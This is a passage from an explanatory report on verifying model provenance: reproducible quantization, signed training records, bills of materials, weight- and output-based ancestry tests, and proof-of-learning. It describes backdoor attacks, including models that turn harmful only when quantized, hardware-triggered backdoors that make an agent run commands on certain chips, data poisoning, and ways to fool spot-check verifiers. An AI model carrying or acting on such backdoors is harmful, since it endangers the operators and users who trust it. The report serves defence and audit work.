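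They also tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. They could reproduce only one of the files from the information on the model cards, which left out two settings.

One was the recipe, which lists the precision of each tensor (a table of weights within the model). A "4-bit" file usually stores some tensors more precisely, and this publisher had often departed from the program's defaults. A rebuilder can read the recipe from the finished file but can't work it out from the name on the model card alone.

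The other was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that lets a processor multiply and add in a single step. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Without contraction, it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01. With contraction, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. The machine is working correctly in both cases, but this kind of difference can change which scale the conversion program chooses.

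With both settings supplied, the results on x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, and on arm64 processors, such as those in recent Macs, were:

| Model | 4-bit, x86 | 8-bit, x86 | 4-bit, arm64 | 8-bit, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Exact | Exact | Exact | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Exact | Exact | Exact | One tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
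| Qwen2.5-7B | No match | Exact | No match | Exact |

That makes seven of eight on x86 and five of eight on arm64. The mismatches in the two files with one differing tensor were harmless, because the processors had stored blocks of zeros as different bytes with the same meaning. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older version of the conversion program, whose results also depended on the instruction set of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but did not find the right one.

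All eight files came from one publisher, who discloses more than most, so the seven-of-eight result is closer to a best case than to an estimate for the whole hub. The result does show that the obstacle for recent files can be as small as a list of precisions and one compiler setting.

### Making honest copies agree

Rebuilders would have much less to guess if every conversion program had contraction switched off. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model into four formats on both an x86 machine and an arm64 machine. Three of the four formats differed between the machines with default settings, but all four matched with contraction off.

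The loss in model quality was negligible in the one case measured. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is about the size of the statistical error. A proposal to make this approach the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate a calibration file from the same sample text its publisher had used, but none of the file's 186 entries came out exactly the same. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantizing the model with the regenerated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, not just name the sample text.

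These tests also began with the converter's own 16-bit GGUF file, and a dishonest converter could have tampered with the model before making that file. For one model, Liu and Tsai also reproduced the 16-bit file exactly from the developer's release.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

A dishonest converter can validly sign a doctored copy. Checking the developer's signature on the original doesn't help, because nobody can tell from the two files' hashes whether the copy is a faithful conversion.

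Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of everything it used: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and other components such as the tokenizer and chat template. Others could then recompute the copy and publish their results in a public log, so most users would not need to do so themselves. If honest conversions always give the same file, one person who honestly recomputes the copy is enough to expose a cheating converter.

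A bank that can recompute the copy can more simply quantize the signed original itself and run the result. The original is four times as large to download as the copy, but the bank no longer needs whoever converted the copy. For a large organisation, this is probably easier than getting an anonymous uploader on a model hub to document the compiler they used.

The developer can also do the conversion. IBM's public code repository *gguf* contains the automated process that IBM uses to convert, quantize, test and publish its Granite models. The repository lists the versions of llama.cpp that worked for most of the language models. Customers who use these copies still have to trust IBM, but they don't have to trust a separate converter.

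### What recomputation can catch

Liu and Tsai set out what a recomputed file can reveal about different kinds of misconduct:

| What happened | What recomputation shows |
|---|---|
| The converter altered the model, and honest conversions all give the same file | The hashes differ, which proves that the converter did not do what it claimed |
| The converter altered the model, but honest conversions can differ | The hashes differ, but the cause could be innocent |
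| The converter chose a harmful calibration file and declared it | The hashes match; the bank knows which file the converter used, but not whether it is safe |
| The original weights were already harmful | The hashes match, because the conversion was honest |

If a checker accepts any close copy because honest conversions can differ, it has only weak evidence against a deliberate attack. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that around two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary variation between machines. A few targeted changes, all small enough to escape their statistical tests, made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

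Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't solve the problem either. If a model has N blocks and an attacker has altered m of them, a checker who recomputes k blocks misses all the changes with a probability of about

e^(−km/N).

A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million of the larger, 256-weight blocks. If 100 of them are bad, the checker has to recompute about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is bad, the checker has to recompute 95% of the model for the same chance.

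### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Tests by the developer or anyone else don't reliably expose harmful original weights, because a model can pass them at full precision and misbehave once somebody quantizes it. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored number, so two full-precision models that behave differently can have almost the same 4-bit copy. Egashira and colleagues used this to make models that looked harmless at full precision but became harmful after an honest third party quantized them.

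In one experiment, researchers measured how often code written by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was free of detectable security flaws. The untouched model scored 71.5% and a doctored version scored 99.9% at full precision, so a buyer comparing the two would have preferred the doctored one. A 4-bit copy of the doctored model scored 20%.

The attack worked on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and could target nine GGUF formats at once. It may not work on every model. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working attack.

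Ordinary testing could help the bank here, although recomputing the copy would not. The doctored models needed no secret trigger, so anyone who tested the 4-bit copy for insecure code would have seen the problem. The bank only has to test the copy itself rather than assume that results from the full-precision model apply to it.

Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them could undo the attack. Too much noise makes the model worse, and the right amount varies between models. A converter that did this would also have to publish the noise it added, or nobody could recompute its file.

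### Faithful copies that do not work

A copy can also fail without any attack. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally that builds on llama.cpp. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although more precise versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched the library's files tensor for tensor, so these conversions were exact even though the resulting models failed the tests.

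The files Patodiya rebuilt had no calibration. For a coding model with 3 billion parameters, adding a calibration file raised the scores of three failed versions from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. But a model from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters worked without calibration, so an operator can't predict from the recipe alone whether a copy will work. All seven failures were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, which suggests that the bank's larger 4-bit model is at much lower risk.

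Supporting files can matter as much as the weights. Two copies from another publisher had no chat template, so the software used a generic one, and they solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101. Such failures are quick to find. A 15-task test took about 30 seconds per file and caught all seven broken files in the Ollama library.

### The same file on different chips

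Even an identical file can behave differently on different hardware, because chips may add the same numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of squaring 0.01 and adding up 10,000 copies of the result. The total should be exactly 1, but on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) it was about 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

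Such differences rarely matter on their own. But a language model chooses each token by comparing scores, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can change the choice and then the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers can change significantly with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, or how many requests the machine processes together. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

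Attackers can exploit the differences too. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers to label a chosen picture correctly on one GPU and incorrectly on another. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for almost every pair of GPUs, and the altered models otherwise performed nearly as well as before. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Sander and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to models that generate text.

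In *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security company CertiK connected Codex, a coding agent, to a model they had modified, then typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on. Opening Calculator is harmless, but an agent with permission to run commands could do something much worse.

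All these attacks require the attacker to know something about the victim's hardware, and the backdoors can be fragile. In Möller and colleagues' image classifiers, a single step of further training on clean data disabled at least 94% of the backdoors. But the bank might never retrain its model, and neither a signature check nor recomputation would reveal a problem, because the file is exactly what it should be.

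The bank should therefore test the exact 4-bit file it will use, with its real tokenizer and chat template, on the same kind of chip and with the same software as its cloud host. CertiK advises auditing a model where it will actually run. A safety score measured by the developer at full precision, or by the bank's engineers on a laptop, is not a substitute. If the host uses several kinds of GPU, the bank needs results from each. It should record the file's hash, the chip and the software version with every set of results, and repeat the tests when any of these changes.

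## Records of how a model was made, and tests of its declared ancestry

Anyone who converts or fine-tunes a model can say which model they started from. The bank can look for support for that claim in a record made during the work, or in the finished model, because weights keep traces of the weights they came from. A record can describe much more than the parent model, including the training data, but the bank has to trust whoever wrote it.

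### How software companies record a build

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a software standard for such records, which list who built a program, by what process and from what inputs. Its designers compare a software bill of materials, a structured list of a program's components, to the ingredients label on food. They compare SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

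SLSA has three levels for builds. At Level 1, the record only has to exist, and anyone could forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build service writes and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also keep its signing key away from any build steps that customers write, and stop one customer's build from affecting another's. To forge a Level 3 record, an attacker would have to exploit a weakness in the service, which is beyond most attackers, according to SLSA.

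SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, a framework for making verifiable claims about how software was produced. An in-toto statement spells out what the signer is claiming about a file, whereas the meaning of a bare signature depends on what the signer and reader have agreed. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes the statement's main parts: the subject, which identifies the file, usually by its hash; the predicate, which is the claim about that file; and the signature, which shows who made the claim. The predicate can include the hashes of everything that went into the file, so a reader can look up statements about each input and trace the file's history.

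Google (2023) suggested extending this to models by treating a training run as a build.

### A record of a fine-tuning run

Suppose the bank downloads the developer's signed release and hires a company to fine-tune it on 20,000 old letters to customers. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a record of such a run should cover: the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run's times, logs and results. Here is a simplified version, with invented and shortened hashes:

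| Field | Entry | What the bank can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fine-tuned weights, hash b20f | The file it received |
| Base model | Developer's weights, hash 7c1e | The developer's signed manifest |
| Data | 20,000 letters, hash 5d93 | The dataset it sent |
| Code | Training script, hash 4a7e | The script, if the company shares it |
| Software | Packaged environment, hash c318 | The package, if it is public |
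| Settings | Learning rate 0.00001, two passes, seed 17 | Nothing |
| Hardware | Eight H100 GPUs, driver version | Nothing |
| Run | Start and end times, hash of the log | The log, if the company hands it over |
| Signature | Key of the training service | The service's published identity |

Changing any entry afterwards would invalidate the signature. Because the bank supplied the data and chose the base model, it can also confirm the first three hashes itself, which most operators can't do. But matching hashes show only that the record names the right inputs. The company could have trained on the bank's letters plus a thousand poisoned examples and left the poisoned ones out of the record. Whether it could hide them depends on who writes the record, the company or a service that monitored the training run.

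A bank that receives many models would want software to read these records. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model must pass before it enters an organisation's systems. The gate checks the file formats, verifies any signatures and records, and scans the files for malicious code. It then admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to review, and logs the reasons. The bank might set the gate to block any model whose base hash is missing from a list of approved releases, and to quarantine any model without a signed training record.

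In one of their examples, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or evidence of origin. If the organisation also opens the file in an isolated test environment and sees it try to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper with planned experiments and no results yet. Tan and colleagues accept that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor, so they also restrict what an admitted model can do, for example which outside servers it can reach. This restriction might well have stopped the agent that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to send credentials out, whatever its records contained.

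### Model cards and bills of materials

Most publishers offer a much less formal record, a hand-written model card describing the model's intended use, performance and limitations. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) counts unchecked cards as self-declared statements, not verifiable evidence.

An AI bill of materials covers some of the same ground in a more structured way. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven G7 countries, published minimum elements for one, in collaboration with the European Commission. There are 50 elements, in seven clusters:

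| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself: author, date, signature, tools |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
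| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security and operating measurements |

The entry for a model's producer can list several companies, such as one that trained the model and another that fine-tuned it. For a dataset, the bill should record who contributed to it and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. If a dataset is synthetic, the bill should describe how its creator made it.

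The bill could make ancestry more prominent. It should name any model that was fine-tuned or distilled to make the current one, but the name goes in a general description along with the current model's capabilities and weaknesses. A separate field for relationships can record that one component derives from another. A supplier can meet the training-method element by linking to a model card, which is the same self-declared document that the bill was supposed to improve on.

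The G7 list specifies what information to provide. CycloneDX, like its rival SPDX, is a file format for recording such information so that programs can read it. A bank with 200 AI systems could search its CycloneDX files in seconds for every system that uses a particular base model, whereas somebody would have to read model cards to find the same systems. A supplier can put false information into any of these formats.

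The G7 list is not mandatory and creates no new requirements, though some countries' laws may already require some of the same information. A supplier could also leave the difficult fields empty. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, sensibly recommends that whoever writes a bill state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. The bank's converter may not know what data the developer used, while the developer may know and prefer not to say. The bank should treat those answers differently.

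A signature on the bill doesn't prove that its contents are true, and CISA leaves accuracy and completeness to separate checks. If the bank had only the model file, it could confirm the hash and the number of weights, but almost nothing in the ten fields that describe each dataset.

### A valid record of a poisoned run

Records from a training service are harder to falsify than a form that a supplier fills in, but they don't show whether the training run itself was compromised. If an intruder on a developer's training cluster plants a backdoor during the run, the service will still hash the backdoored weights and sign the usual record, and every check that the bank makes will succeed. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" this gap rather than close it, because the operator now has to trust the signer instead of the file. They cite the backdoored LiteLLM release,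 which came out of the project's own build system and so carried valid signatures.

Even a completely accurate record can describe a poisoned model. If someone slipped 250 bad documents into the training data, the record would list the correct hash of a dataset that contained them. A developer that wanted to plant a secret loyalty could also keep excellent records, and SLSA says that it does not address producers who set out to make malicious software.

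Moving trust from a file to its signer is still useful if the signer is easier to check. SLSA is designed so that experts can examine a small number of build services carefully, and software can then automatically check the many files those services produce. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a training platform on the same principle. Customers upload a model, data and settings, but can't run their own code on the machines. The platform trains the model, hashes everything that goes in or comes out, and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. The company that fine-tuned the bank's model could not have hidden a thousand extra examples from such a platform.

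This approach limits flexibility. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so it could not have trained the bank's assistant. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. That might work for fine-tuning, which a company can do on a few machines rented for an afternoon, but a leading developer seems unlikely to train its next model on somebody else's locked-down platform. If the developer trains on its own cluster and signs its own records, the bank still has to trust the developer. The records then mainly help the developer catch its own insiders, provided they can't reach the signing key.

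Cesarano and Monperrus propose reducing what the signer has to vouch for. Anyone with the inputs can repeat the steps that always give the same output, such as preparing the data, and compare hashes. Only the training would then have to be taken on trust, unless cryptographic proofs or special hardware can eventually make that trust unnecessary.

Records may be most useful after something has gone wrong. After finding the abuse material in LAION-5B, the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. Nobody could do this automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models made from it. If each of those models had come with a record containing the dataset's hash, a simple search would have found them.

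### Models with many parents

Many models have more than one parent. Merging two models by averaging their weights produces a model that inherits from both. A distilled model inherits from its teacher as well as from the model that supplied its starting weights. For instance, NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B started from a model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's own R1.

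R1's history is in dispute. According to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek extracted reasoning abilities from American models to train R1. If that is right, the NVIDIA model descends partly from American models through a Chinese one, and no American developer would have signed a record of its models' contribution.

*Software attestations* lets one statement link to any number of related files, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the limits of in-toto and SLSA when they say that these can represent only steps with a single parent. But there is no agreed way to record how each parent contributed, for example as a source of weights, a teacher or a judge of answers. Companies also have reasons not to disclose a full list of parents, which might reveal trade secrets or invite a lawsuit.

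### Comparing weights

If a supplier won't name a model's parents, or the bank doubts the answer, it can examine the model. The simplest test compares the suspect's weights with those of the supposed parent. Take one matrix from each model and treat it as a long list of numbers, u and v. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If two such matrices were random and independent, positive and negative products would almost cancel, and the similarity would typically be within about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, of zero. If fine-tuning moved the weights by 5% of their overall size in an unrelated direction, the similarity would be

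1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

Rounding errors of 10% would still leave the similarity at about 0.995. The bank could therefore turn the numbers in its 4-bit file back into approximate weights, compare them with the developer's release, and be confident that one came from the other. It could not conclude that the copy was clean, because the similarity would still be about 0.999 if the converter had added a backdoor with a small amount of fine-tuning.

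The simple test is easy to defeat because the units within a layer have no natural order. An intermediary can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weight matrices no longer line up with the parent's, and their similarity drops to nearly zero.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program released in April 2026, tests whether models are related by first comparing their architectures and then making five comparisons of their weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the kit leaves tokenizers out of the final score because models can share a tokenizer without sharing ancestry. StableLM and Pythia, for example, use the same tokenizer, although neither inherited weights from the other. The kit can compare two models directly or search for a model's relatives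 among about 150 base models.

Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports that the kit was right on 96.4% of 111 pairs of models in Cisco's own test. All four errors were missed relationships, in models that had undergone extreme distillation or major structural changes. Together with Cisco's reported F1 score of 0.963, these figures imply that the kit missed 4 of 56 related pairs, or about 7%, and wrongly linked none of the 55 unrelated pairs.

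With only 55 unrelated pairs, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 5%. That matters little to a bank checking one declared parent. But at that rate, a search through 150 base models could turn up seven or eight false relatives.

### Testing whether two models started independently

A similarity score doesn't show how likely unrelated models are to score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this, using the same freedom to shuffle units that makes the simple comparison fail.

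Before training, the units of a layer are random and interchangeable. If models A and B began from separate random weights, the order of A's units has nothing to do with the order of B's, so shuffling A should make it neither more nor less similar to B on average. If B descends from A, their units line up, and shuffling A destroys the match. The tester makes T shuffled copies of A and counts the number r that are at least as similar to B as the original is. The result is a p-value:

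p = (r + 1) ÷ (T + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar to B as the original, p is 0.01. Two independently trained models would give a result this extreme at most 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. The tester can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

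Someone who deliberately shuffles a stolen model defeats this version too. A second version first matches the units of the two models by how they respond to the same text. It still worked after shuffling, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch, but it no longer gives an exact p-value. It could also show which parts of a model came from another, such as the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to initialize Llama 3.2 3B.

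Neither version of the test shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. A model trained from random weights on another model's outputs will pass as independent. That result is correct, because the test checks only whether the two models' weights share an origin, but the new model may still have learned a good deal from the old one.

### Tests that use only outputs

A customer who rents access to a model can't compare its weights with those of its supposed parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) instead use the tendency of related models to continue a text in the same way. They give both models many prompts and count how often the continuations agree. Because any two competent models will often agree, they also measure how often the suspect model agrees with a group of unrelated models, and compare the two results.

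On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. That is accurate enough for choosing which suppliers to question, but not accurate enough to be the only evidence against one.

Extensive further training can make a descendant's answers differ enough from its parent's to hide the relationship. Two unrelated models can appear related if they learned from the same teacher. A host can also interfere with the test by adding instructions or filters that change what the customer sees.

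### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

In August 2026, researchers from the companies Cisco and VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry remains detectable after a different company has retrained and renamed it (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Models don't have passports*). They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA openly built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own base models, so the researchers knew each model's documented ancestry.

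Cisco compared the models' weights. VAIL ran each model on the same fixed inputs and compared the scores the models gave to possible next tokens. This tests behaviour, but it requires more than the text a chatbot shows its users. For each Nemotron model, the researchers then found the closest relatives in a large catalogue (15 by Cisco's method, 100 by VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models.

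| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of closest relatives, by weights | Qwen share of closest relatives, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order, and chance would produce an ordering this clear at most about once in 50,000 tries. The second row shows that NVIDIA's own models were no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average when compared by weights, but were closer when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which a test of behaviour might detect and a test of weights would not. Chang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

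These averages are little guide to any single model. Measured by weights, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own bases. Measured by behaviour, at least one model with a Qwen base had no Qwen models among its 100 closest relatives. The study is good evidence that ancestry leaves traces after retraining, but it does not give the bank a number that would settle where a particular model came from. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

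### Undisclosed base models

In the best-documented case of hidden ancestry, three developers, two of them students at Stanford, released a model called Llama3-V in 2024 that could interpret images, and said they had built it on Meta's Llama 3. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese team had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised and withdrew the model.

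MiniCPM-Llama3-V was built on Llama 3, so the developers' statement was true but incomplete. A bank that compared the weights only with Llama 3 would have confirmed the declared ancestor but missed the undeclared one in between. An operator should therefore compare a model with both its declared parent and that parent's other descendants.

In March 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor announced its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The company confirmed this after a user spotted the word "kimi" in the model's internal name. Cursor's maker had done a great deal of further training and said its use of Kimi was licensed, so the problem was nondisclosure rather than theft. Customers could not have checked the model's origin by comparing its weights with Kimi's, because the company never released Composer 2's weights.

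Such omissions make it hard to know how widely any base model is used. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already common across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

### What shared ancestry says about risk

An undeclared parent model matters partly because some flaws pass from parent to child. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, and Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which specially built backdoors also passed from a teacher model to its student. Renaming a model and training it further therefore doesn't show that it is free of its parent's flaws. Ancestry also affects what a model can pick up later, since hidden traits seem to pass much more easily between models that share a base.

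Still, a model descended from a flawed one may not have the flaw. Further training weakens some backdoors and removes others, so the bank would have to test its own copy. A model built on an unrelated base may also be unsafe, because two developers can gather the same poisoned web pages.

Chang and colleagues argue that judging these risks by a publisher's nationality, as people often do, mixes up separate questions. If the bank is worried that a foreign company could read its customers' messages or switch the assistant off, it needs to know who hosts the model and who can update it. A Chinese open-weight model on the bank's own servers need not give its developer either power, while an American service might send data abroad. If the bank is worried about inherited behaviour, the nationality of the last publisher is a poor guide, as with the Nemotron models built on Qwen.

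Knowing a model's ancestry is most useful once someone has found a specific flaw. If researchers published the trigger for a backdoor in a popular base model, an operator that knew its model's parents could try the trigger on its own copy the same day. An operator that knew only the publisher's name might not realise that the warning applied to its model.

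## Proving which data and procedure produced the weights

A signed training record is only as reliable as its signer, and comparing weights can show which earlier models a model was derived from but not what data it was trained on. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that others can check by computation. The developer first commits to a dataset and training program by publishing their hashes, so that it can't change them later without being detected. After training, it has to convince a verifier that the weights came from that data and program, ideally without revealing the data.

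The verifier could repeat the training, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. A practical method has to use far less computing than training and still catch a developer that lies. In particular, the developer must not be able to invent the intermediate stages of training, or find an innocent-looking second dataset that would lead to the same weights.

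### Saved checkpoints and spot checks

Training consists of many small steps, so a verifier can repeat a few of them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this mainly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it. During training, the owner regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which examples the model saw between checkpoints. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. It then loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow, and compares its result W′ with the owner's next checkpoint W.

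Because different machines round differently, the verifier has to accept a result that is merely close:

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance. On a small image classifier, the error after repeating a single step was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. After repeating the whole run it was about 96%, so only short segments are worth comparing. The largest model Jia and colleagues tested was ResNet-50, another image classifier.

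Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, exploited the tolerance by inventing intermediate checkpoints and slightly altering the training examples until the false history passed. In most of their tests, this took less work than honest training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reports that a history checked with a tolerance can also fit a different dataset. This problem matters more to a bank, which wants to know about the data, than to the owner of a stolen model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the problem as unsolved.

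Choi and colleagues closed off the known attacks. In their protocol, the developer has to compute the random seed for training from the hashes of all its examples d₁ to dₐ and a 32-bit number r of its own choosing:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, and changing one letter in one document changes both completely. A cheater therefore can't tailor examples to produce the weights they want, because they have to choose the examples before they know what the weights will be.

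The verifier also exploits the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Let L(d, W) be the model's loss on document d, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − L(d, W).

Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.2, while the loss on one document falls from 3.2 at one checkpoint to 3.0 at the next. The document's score, which is the average loss minus its own loss, rises from 0 to 0.2. This suggests that the model trained on the document between the two checkpoints. The score then fades over later checkpoints. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, and the verifier then re-runs only the segments that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and the memorisation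 effect on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The memorisation score can't reveal data that the developer left off its list, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Re-running a segment of the training can reveal such data, but only if the verifier chooses the right segment. In one experiment, this exposed a segment to which the developer had added just 5% undeclared computer code. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody can hash the data in advance because it doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn a raw model into an assistant.

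### How many steps to re-run

If a developer falsified a fraction f of its training steps and the verifier re-runs k steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance of catching at least one false step is about 95%. If only one step in a million is false, the same 300 re-runs have a 0.03% chance of catching it. As with spot checks of a converted model, reliably catching a single change would mean repeating nearly all the work.

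The formula assumes that the developer can't predict which steps the verifier will choose. It therefore doesn't apply to the original proof-of-learning, whose verifier re-ran the largest updates, so a cheating developer knew to keep the false ones small. An earlier paper, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), let the verifier choose after the developer had committed to its checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) makes the choice with randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The developer commits after every pass through the data, keeps the randomly selected segments and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage.

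Random checks work well against a developer that cut corners throughout training, but a backdoor may need only 250 documents, as Souly and colleagues found. Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, gives a sense of scale. According to Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, its training took 80,957 steps, most of which processed 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents of average length. If a developer had slipped 250 undeclared documents into such a run, 300 random re-runs would have had these chances of finding a false step:

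| How the developer spread the documents | False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One per step | 250 | 60% |
| 25 per step | 10 | 3.6% |
| All in one step | 1 | 0.4% |

A single training step might not be enough to teach the model a backdoor, but a developer that expects random checks has good reason to concentrate the poison in as few steps as will work.

### Repeating the training exactly

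The tolerance would be unnecessary if the verifier's machine produced exactly the same numbers as the developer's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to do this on different graphics processors. Both sides calculate at higher precision than the model needs and then round, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally, two results still fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the developer's machine gets 0.12449 and the verifier's gets 0.12451, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.124 and 0.125. To prevent this mismatch, the developer logs that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too.

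The two sides can now compare their final hashes. If these differ, they compare the hashes of their checkpoints from halfway through training. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half. Otherwise, it began in the first. They keep halving the range until they find the first step where their results differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then repeat that one step to see who is wrong.

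Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The auditor still has to repeat the entire training, so the method suits a small job that a customer has reason to question. If the bank suspected that the company it hired had added examples to its 20,000 letters, a second company could prove it by repeating the fine-tuning.

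Storing all the rounding decisions takes space. *Hawkeye* (2026) avoids storing them by reproducing NVIDIA's matrix multiplication bit for bit on an ordinary processor, given only the type of graphics processor the developer used. It matched every multiplication in its tests, with matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the work in training.

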